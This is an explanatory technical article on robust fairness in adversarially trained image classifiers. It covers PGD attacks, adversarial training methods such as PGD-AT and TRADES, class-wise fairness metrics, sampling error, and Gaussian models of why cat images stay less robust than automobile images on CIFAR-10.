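# Robust fairness in adversarially trained image classifiers

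## Adversarial attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to see, can make the classifier choose the wrong class. The main defence is adversarial training (AT), in which engineers attack the training images and fit the network to the altered versions. This works, but much better for some classes than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used AT to train a ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs with the same number of images in each of its ten classes. The network correctly classified 67% of "automobile" images and 17% of "cat" images under attack, compared with 93% and 65% without an attack. After ordinary training, accuracy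 on unaltered images varied less between classes (each had an error rate of about 7%, give or take five points), but the same attack fooled the network every time.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and worst-class robust accuracy is the robust accuracy of the lowest-scoring class, here 17% for cats. Robust fairness means similar robust accuracy across image classes, whereas fairness elsewhere in machine learning usually means equal treatment of groups of people. The two can overlap. Xu and colleagues give the example of a face-identification system that protects some ethnic communities better than others, but their experiments use images of objects, animals and digits.

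### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Most work limits the change in the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The usual perturbation budget, epsilon, is 8/255 when these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker with this budget can change all 3,072 values at once, but each by at most 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

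The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both an attack and a defence on it. The attacker knows the network's weights and searches within the budget for the change that raises the loss the most, the loss being a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. The search goes like this:

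1. Add a random amount between −epsilon and +epsilon to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each value rose.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, alpha: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. This is the projection.
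5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ for the right label and $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

If the random start moves the earlier pixel value of 120 to 125 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 raise it to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately. To a first approximation, the most damaging move is therefore a full step on every value, however small its gradient.

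### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average of those losses low. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the attacked images. This procedure, called PGD-AT, is the standard form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 in training and 20 steps for their hardest test.

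Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate it. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A point with much higher loss that gradients cannot find may still exist. They also cited Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss fell steadily.

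Adversarial training depends on a strong inner attack to produce robust networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less computation than PGD because it uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. At large budgets, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Their best PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower than the 95.2% the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

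### TRADES and later refinements

TRADES, the other common starting point, makes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: natural error, where the network is wrong on the clean image, and boundary error, where it is right but so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can change its prediction. Their toy example, in which points lie on a line and labels alternate in stripes of width epsilon, shows how much the two can differ. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can flip its prediction on every point. One that always predicts the same label is wrong on half the points, and attacks can't add to its errors.

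The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The left-hand term fits the prediction on the clean image to its label. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The factor $1/\lambda$, which many later papers write as $\beta$, sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and a factor of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack.

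The right-hand consistency term does not include the label, so it does not penalize the network for calling a cat a dog both before and after the attack. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) therefore gives this term more weight on images whose correct class gets a low probability, and fits the labels on attacked images instead of clean ones.

Two other techniques modify the network's weights and can be used with any of these losses. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. This favours solutions where small weight changes have little effect on the loss, which tend to perform better on new images. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing, which smooths out the noise of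 single updates. It helps less late in training, once the networks being averaged have all overfitted.

PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and AWP are old methods but still in use. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, provides them as its baselines for adversarial training.

### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks that someone has tried. PGD with a poor step size or too few steps misses adversarial examples, and some defences distort the gradients that PGD relies on. In both cases, the weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack (AA) reduces this risk by running four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack,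 uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The fixed settings matter because they prevent a defence's developers from choosing attack parameters that favour it.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, at a budget of 4/255, for models trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. For eleven of those models, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. The ranking can also change. One model leads another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trails it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. A two-point gain measured only with PGD is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.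 Xu and colleagues' 67% and 17% are also PGD figures. AutoAttack would probably lower both, but the 50-point gap between them is far too large to come from the choice of attack.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it as the standard test but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a specific defence.

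### The datasets and the current records

Research on robust fairness mostly uses three collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects, scenes, people | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | 10 | 26,032 | 1,595 to 5,099 |

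Worst-class accuracy is imprecise when each class has few test images. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 per class, a single image changes its class's accuracy by one percentage point. SVHN is the only one of the three datasets with unequal class sizes (it has about three times as many ones as nines), so part of any accuracy gap between its classes may come from the amount of data.

Average robust accuracy has risen a long way since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 model had 44.78% robust accuracy and 75.13% clean accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these records may understate what is now possible. Most models are well below the records, and the mean robust accuracy of all 98 CIFAR-10 models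 was 53.44%.

Much of the rise came from scale and extra data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, weight averaging, a large transformer network and 50 million synthetic images from a generative model. With a smaller transformer and shorter training, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with the original training set alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic.

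The robust accuracy of small networks without such help has barely improved. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists AWP at 50.09% on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a new training method that needs little computation. Only PGD-AT with weight averaging does better in that comparison, and it takes several times as much computation. Most research on robust fairness uses networks of about this size, so an average near 50% on CIFAR-10 is normal for that work, though it is about 25 points below the record.

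Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used scaling trends to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

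### What the average leaves out

RobustBench records one clean and one robust accuracy per model, each an average over all classes. A network at 75% could have every class near 75%, or it could have most classes at 80% or more and cats at 30%. The training objective has the same blind spot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, make this visible by rewriting the min-max problem class by class. With $C$ equally large classes, and $P_c$ for the distribution of images in class $c$, it becomes

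$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Grouping the loss by class leaves the objective unchanged. Each of the $C$ classes has the same fixed weight, $1/C$, however badly the network does on it. An update that lowers the loss on automobiles by 0.2 and raises the loss on cats by 0.1 improves the objective by exactly as much as it would with the two classes swapped. Average accuracy also weights the classes equally, so 67% on automobiles and 17% on cats give the same average as 42% on both.

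Adversarial training minimises an average over equally weighted classes, which explains how a large gap between classes can go uncorrected, but not what causes it. Ordinary training minimises the same kind of average, yet Xu and colleagues found that it gave clean error rates of 1.8% for automobiles and 11.3% for cats, a gap of less than ten points. Something about the attacked images must therefore raise the error much more for cats than for automobiles.

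## How the gap between classes is measured

Measuring the gap requires only a separate accuracy for each class. The table gives the figures from Xu and colleagues for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including automobile and cat, as percentages of each class's test images. Robust error is measured under 20-step PGD.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, PGD-AT | Robust error, PGD-AT |
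|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

Compared with ordinary training, after which every attack succeeded, adversarial training cut the robust error by 65.7 points for automobiles and by only 17.3 for cats, while the clean error rose by 4.3 points for automobiles and 23.5 for cats. Cats therefore lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. (The paper's figures for cats differ slightly from place to place, with a clean error of 32.8% in the text and 34.8% in the full table.)

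The gap also appears without an attack, since the spread in clean error between the best and worst class tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The order of the classes differs slightly between clean and robust error. For example, dogs have a higher clean error than deer but a lower robust error.

### How widely the gap holds

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a larger network, with attacks that limit the overall (ℓ2) size of the change to an image, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to images and comes with a mathematical guarantee. On SVHN, robust error ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8.

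*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) compares six datasets. The table gives the difference between the best and worst class in percentage points. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, much like CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
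|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The gap is wider in the right-hand column for all six, but the starting points differ a lot. Ordinary training already leaves classes 30 points or more apart on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the nearly even start on CIFAR-10 is not typical. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) concludes from such gaps that adversarial training is not what makes some classes weak. This conclusion fits ImageNet reasonably well but fits CIFAR-10 poorly, because the gap there grows about fivefold.

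The choice of network matters less. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. They compared these profiles between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. Between different architectures, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the weight decay or the learning-rate schedule left it above 0.97. The lowest value was 0.64, between two small networks on MNIST, probably because networks get nearly every MNIST digit right, so chance has more influence on the profile. Most of these networks had ordinary training, but five adversarially trained ImageNet networks also had similarities above 0.92.

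The weakest class doesn't depend much on the attack or the defence. Tian and colleagues ran five attacks against four defences on CIFAR-10, and in all twenty combinations automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least. But Benz and colleagues found that dogs did worst under most natural, non-adversarial corruptions, such as frost or pixelation.

### The metrics

Researchers use several single-number measures of the gap to compare training methods. In the formulas, $a_c$ is the robust accuracy of class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_c$. The last column gives each measure's value for Xu and colleagues' PGD-AT network, which has an average robust accuracy of 44.7% across the ten classes.

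| Metric | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class robust accuracy | $\min_c a_c$ | 17.3% |
| Range | $\max_c a_c - \min_c a_c$ | 48.4 points |
| Class-wise variance | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c (a_c-\bar a)^2$ | 243 |
| Normalised standard deviation | $\frac{1}{\bar a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_c (a_c-\bar a)^2}$ | 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient | $\frac{1}{2C^2\bar a}\sum_i\sum_j \lvert a_i-a_j\rvert$ | 0.20 |

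Worst-class accuracy should be high and the other four measures low. Variance is in squared percentage points, so its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret. Here it shows that a typical class lies about 16 points from the average. Some papers calculate variance from fractions instead of percentages, which turns 243 into 0.0243. The measures in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) include the normalised standard deviation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average accuracy. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average absolute difference in accuracy between all pairs of classes, divided by twice the average accuracy. It is 0 when all classes are equal and approaches 1 as robustness becomes concentrated in a single class.

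Range and variance measure only evenness, and a network can be evenly bad. The extreme case is Xu and colleagues' ordinary network, which scores 0% under attack in every class and so has a range and a variance of zero. (Its Gini coefficient is undefined, because the average is zero.)

Real methods have the same problem. In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard gradient-based attack. The methods included plain TRADES, their own worst-class adversarial training (WAT), and cost-sensitive learning, which raises the weight of every class below the average.

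| Method | Average | Worst class | Variance (from fractions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.38% | 24.1% | 0.0269 |
| WAT | 47.57% | 33.3% | 0.0147 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.60% | 31.3% | 0.0027 |

Cost-sensitive learning has by far the lowest variance across classes, less than a fifth of WAT's, but its accuracy is two points lower than WAT's on the worst class and six points lower on average. It narrowed the gap largely by lowering accuracy on the strong classes, which reduces variance just as raising accuracy on the weak ones does.

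### The rho score

Li and Liu proposed a score, rho, that combines the gain for the worst class with the loss on average. Both are relative to a baseline, which is the same training without the fairness method. With $W$ for worst-class accuracy and $A$ for average accuracy,

$$\rho = \frac{W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{base}}}{W_{\text{base}}} - \frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

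Rho is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy, so it is positive when the worst class gains proportionally more than the average loses. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was 21.7% with TRADES and 30.1% with WAT, a relative gain of 8.4/21.7 = 0.387. Average accuracy fell from 48.64% to 46.04%, a relative loss of 2.60/48.64 = 0.053. Rho is therefore 0.387 − 0.053 = 0.334.

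Because rho measures changes relative to each baseline, one percentage point of worst-class accuracy changes it by 1/21.7 = 0.046, while one point of average accuracy changes it by 1/48.64 = 0.021. A method can therefore lose slightly more than two points of average accuracy for each point it gains on the worst class without lowering rho. A stronger setting of WAT gained one more point on the worst class (31.1%) and lost two more on average (43.98%), leaving rho almost unchanged at 0.337. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the classifier's use, which rho does not take into account.

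Rho also becomes unstable when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is near zero. On CIFAR-100, TRADES correctly classified one of the 100 test images in its worst class under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A version of Xu and colleagues' fair training method got two right, so its relative gain was 100% and its rho was 0.900, although its average accuracy fell by two and a half points. Under AutoAttack, both methods got one image right and the same network's rho was −0.105, so a single image accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two rho values.

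Rho values from papers with different baselines are not comparable. Rho is safer to read alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it. *DAFA* (2024), a later method, reports all three.

### Scoring classes without an attack

Per-class accuracy normally requires someone to attack every test image. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, avoid this by using the network's confidence on images that nobody has attacked. If $p_y$ is the probability of the right class and $p_j$ that of another class, the score of one image is

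$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big(p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\;0\Big).$$

An image with probability 0.7 on the right class and 0.2 on the runner-up has a score $g$ of 1.25 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.63, and a misclassified image has a score of 0. GF-Score builds on the GREAT Score, under which $g$ is a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 size of the change needed to alter the prediction. GREAT averages $g$ over images from a generative model, while GF-Score averages it within each class and then computes the range, the Gini coefficient and the lowest of the class averages. The guarantee depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

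Shah and colleagues scored 22 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four, which fits the attack-based results. Two ImageNet networks had a class with a score of 0.000, and the worst classes of the other three scored only 0.003 to 0.009. Because the score is a lower bound, a zero means that the method can guarantee nothing for that class, but it doesn't prove that an attack would succeed on every image.

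The paper also reports a tension between robustness and fairness, because networks with a higher overall score tend to have a wider range. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between overall score and range is 0.90. But in the same table, the correlation between overall score and the Gini coefficient is −0.81, so the more robust networks are mostly fairer by that measure.

Both results are correct, because the range measures absolute differences between classes and the Gini coefficient measures relative ones. If every class's score doubles, the range doubles and the Gini coefficient stays the same. If every class's score rises by the same fixed amount, the range stays the same and the Gini coefficient falls. In the more robust networks, the strong classes gained more points than the weak ones, but the weak classes' scores grew by a larger factor, so the range rose while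 the Gini coefficient fell.

Two of the networks show how far the measures can part:

| Network | Weakest class | Strongest class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

Engstrom2019 has the narrower range and would count as fairer on that measure, even though Augustin_WRN_ext scores higher on every class: its weakest class beats the strongest class of Engstrom2019. Relative measures have the opposite weakness. If a network's accuracy on two classes rises from 10% and 20% to 30% and 55%, its Gini coefficient falls, although the gap grows from 10 points to 25. Worst-class accuracy avoids both problems but ignores accuracy on all the other classes.

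Differences in confidence probably also explain some of the reported tension, because the scores behind these ranges depend on how confident a network is as well as how robust it is. Gowal2020 and Augustin2020 have similar robust accuracy on the leaderboard (74.5% and 72.9%), but their scores are 0.111 and 0.488. A network that spreads its probability across many classes gets low scores in every class, and therefore a narrow range, however well it withstands attack. The correlations weaken to 0.60 for range and −0.67 for Gini when the leaderboard's attack-based accuracy replaces the overall score.

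### Sampling error

A class's measured accuracy would change somewhat with a different set of test images. For a true accuracy $a$ and $n$ test images, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so at 35% accuracy the standard error is 1.5 points and the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points. The margin for the average accuracy over all 10,000 images is only about 1 point. A CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so at 35% accuracy the margin is more than 9 points.

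Differences between two methods are harder to judge. If their errors were independent, the margin on the difference between two accuracies near 35% would be about 4 points. But both methods are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. The margin then depends on how many images the two disagree on. If two networks disagree on 150 of the 1,000 cat images, it is about 2.4 points. A table of accuracies doesn't include that count, so a difference of two or three points in the worst class is uncertain from the table alone.

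By this standard, WAT's gain of 8.4 points over TRADES is much larger than the noise. Its lead over cost-sensitive learning under AutoAttack, 30.1% to 29.2%, amounts to nine images and could easily be due to chance. The same uncertainty affects rho, whose value of 0.334 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 if the errors were independent. Shared test images would narrow that margin by an unknown amount.

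Worst-class accuracy is also too low on average, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. The lowest-scoring class is often one that is weak and also scored below its true accuracy by chance. If all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had a true robust accuracy of 25% and were tested on 100 images each, the worst would still measure about 15% and the best about 36%. With ten classes at 50% and 1,000 images each, the worst would measure about 47.6%. The bias is smaller when one class is clearly the weakest, as cats are after PGD-AT. It grows as a fairness method brings the weakest classes closer together in accuracy, so worst-class accuracy slightly understates what such methods achieve.

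Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for groups of people, and the arithmetic is the same for image classes. They showed that range, variance and four related measures all overstate disparity. For variance there is an exact expression, where $\mu_c$ is the true accuracy of class $c$ and $\sigma_c$ its standard error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{variance of the } \mu_c + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \sigma_c^2.$$

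This holds when the variance is calculated by dividing by $C-1$ instead of $C$. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. On CIFAR-10 the correction is at most 2.5 squared points, which is negligible compared with the variance of 243. On CIFAR-100 it is at most 25, or about an eighth of the variance of 213 that Tian and colleagues measured after adversarial training. Most of the CIFAR-100 variance is therefore real, although much of the 44-point range may be due to chance.

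Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an error margin by resampling the test data, makes the bias worse because it adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate on 100 groups of 50 people, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups never included the true value of zero. After they corrected for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals included it.

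A partial remedy for CIFAR-100 is to average the lowest classes instead of reporting only the lowest one. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* uses the worst 10% of classes, and *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, which found a CIFAR-100 class with zero robust accuracy, also reports the worst 20%. Averaging ten classes brings the number of images back to 1,000, so the figure is much steadier. It is still too low, because the ten classes rank lowest partly by chance. In the example with 100 identical classes at 25%, the worst ten would average about 18%. Choosing the weakest classes on one set of images and measuring them on another would remove the bias.

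### Checkpoints and weak attacks

Training produces a new version of the network, or checkpoint, after every pass through the data, and researchers must choose which one to report. Class accuracies vary a lot between checkpoints, especially early in training. Benz and colleagues found that they settled only after the learning rate dropped. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy therefore tends to select a score raised by chance, just as taking the minimum across classes tends to select one lowered by chance. If researchers use the test images to choose the checkpoint, chance inflates the reported result.

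Using held-back training images to make the choice avoids this, but the held-back sets are small. Li and Liu kept 300 images per class for CIFAR-10, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at 30% accuracy. For CIFAR-100 they kept 30 per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by more than three points.

The rule must also be the same for every method. If the new method's checkpoint is chosen for its worst-class accuracy and the baseline's for its average accuracy, part of the apparent gain comes from the difference in rules. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* therefore includes a comparison in which worst-class accuracy on held-out images determines when training stops. It also reports a spread for some worst-class scores, including one of 30.8% plus or minus 5.2 points. When scores vary that much, one training run per method is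 weak evidence for a gain of a few points.

Weak attacks distort the comparison further because they overestimate robust accuracy most for the weak classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced one-step FGSM with PGD on a PGD-AT network, robust accuracy fell by 9.6 points for automobiles and 16.2 for cats. Even PGD can be too weak, because the gradient gives little direction on images where the network's probabilities are nearly even, and such images are common in the weak classes. When Tian and colleagues sharpened the probabilities before computing the gradient, the average robust accuracy of a defence with especially even probabilities fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points for horses, but from 34.5% to 17.6% for cats and from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer.

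A method can look fair because PGD fails on the classes the method was meant to help. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, WAT led cost-sensitive learning on the worst class by 2.8 points under 100-step PGD but by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

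## Why adversarial training widens the gap

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training protects classes so unequally. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists three explanations from earlier work: how features are distributed across groups, differences in the inherent difficulty of the classes, and biased representations from pre-training. The explanation based on difficulty has the most developed theory, which starts from a two-class problem simple enough to solve exactly.

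### Classes with unequal spread

Xu and colleagues modelled two equally common classes as Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points, one wider than the other. Each point has $d$ values, which have mean $\eta$ and standard deviation $K\sigma$ in the hard class, with $K$ greater than 1, and mean $-\eta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the easy class. A linear classifier separates the clouds with one flat boundary, and more points from the wide cloud fall on the wrong side.

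The most damaging attack of size $\epsilon$ subtracts $\epsilon$ from every value of a hard point and adds $\epsilon$ to every value of an easy point. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising clean error on two clouds whose centres have moved closer together, from $\pm\eta$ to $\pm(\eta-\epsilon)$.

With one value per point, the calculation takes a few lines. Let the hard class have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the easy class mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The classifier chooses a boundary $b$ and labels everything above it as hard. Its average error is lowest where the two bell curves have the same height:

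$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(b-2)^2/8} = e^{-(b+2)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $3b^2+20b+12-8\ln 2=0$, so the ordinary boundary is at −0.34. An attack with an epsilon of 0.5 moves the centres to 1.5 and −1.5. The same method then gives a boundary of −0.08, so training against the attack moves the boundary towards the hard class.

| Boundary | Hard class, clean error | Easy class, clean error | Hard class, robust error | Easy class, robust error |
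|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−0.34) | 12.1% | 4.8% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Robust (−0.08) | 14.9% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 7.8% |

The average robust error falls by only half a point, from 15.1% to 14.6%, while the gap between the classes grows from less than 6 points to almost 14. The move pays because the easy class is more tightly packed. The attack pushes a dense part of the easy cloud up against the old boundary, so moving the boundary right by 0.1 rescues 1.9% of the easy points and loses only 1.3% of the hard ones. The average keeps improving until those two rates are equal. (A boundary at −0.5 would give both classes the same robust error, but a higher average.)

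Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary moves in this direction for any $K$ above 1, any number of dimensions and any epsilon smaller than $\eta$. As a corollary, they showed that robust training raises clean error for the hard class and lowers it for the easy one. They also simulated the problem in two dimensions, with variances of 2 and 1, and saw the same shift in a logistic regression and a small neural network.

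In the example, adversarial training raises the average clean error only from 8.5% to 8.8% but widens the clean gap from about 7 points to 12. The wider gap in the model is therefore not just a side effect of lower average accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, though, some of the model's predictions are wrong. It predicts that clean error falls for easy classes, but clean error rose for every class, even automobiles. It also predicts that the hard class becomes less robust than after ordinary training, but cats became somewhat more robust. Both errors probably arise because the model's ordinary classifier is already almost as robust as its adversarially trained one, while real networks with ordinary training rely on patterns so fragile that the attack always succeeds.

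Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analysed a Gaussian model that does include fragile patterns. In their example, both classes have the same spread, and each point has four strong features with a mean of 1 (−1 in the other class) and 48 weak ones with a mean of 0.5 (or −0.5). An attack of 0.75 can reverse the weak features but not the strong ones, so the robust classifier ignores the weak ones. According to their formulas, this raises clean error from 0.003% to 2.3% in both classes if the classes are equally common. If one class is 7.4 times as common as the other, the rare class's clean error rises from below 0.1% to 50%, while the common class's stays below 0.1%.

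Losing fragile features can therefore explain why every class on CIFAR-10 lost clean accuracy. It can't explain the gap by itself, because two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread always have the same error. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so the gap must come from differences in their spread or in their positions relative to each other.

### Closeness to other classes

In *DAFA*, Lee and colleagues emphasise a class's position relative to the other classes. When an attack on a cat image succeeds, the network usually predicts a similar class, such as dog. Dog is also one of the weaker classes, so a network that favoured easy classes should instead predict automobile or ship. A two-class model can't distinguish a preference for easy classes from a preference for nearby ones, because the only wrong answer for the harder class is both the easier class and the nearest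 one.

They keep Xu and colleagues' two clouds but vary the distance between them. Their first theorem is that the hard class's error falls as the classes move apart, both in ordinary training on clean data and in robust training under attack. Their second is that the gap between the two classes' errors also shrinks with distance in both settings. A corollary, which requires a large number of dimensions, is that switching from ordinary to robust training widens this gap more for close classes than for distant ones.

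In the one-dimensional example, moving the centres from 2 and −2 to 3 and −3 reduces the gap in robust error after robust training from almost 14 points to less than 4. But both theorems assume that one class is wider than the other. With equal spreads the gap is zero at any distance, so in this model closeness only amplifies a difference that spread creates. The two explanations are less opposed here than they seem, because an attack has the same effect as moving the classes closer together.

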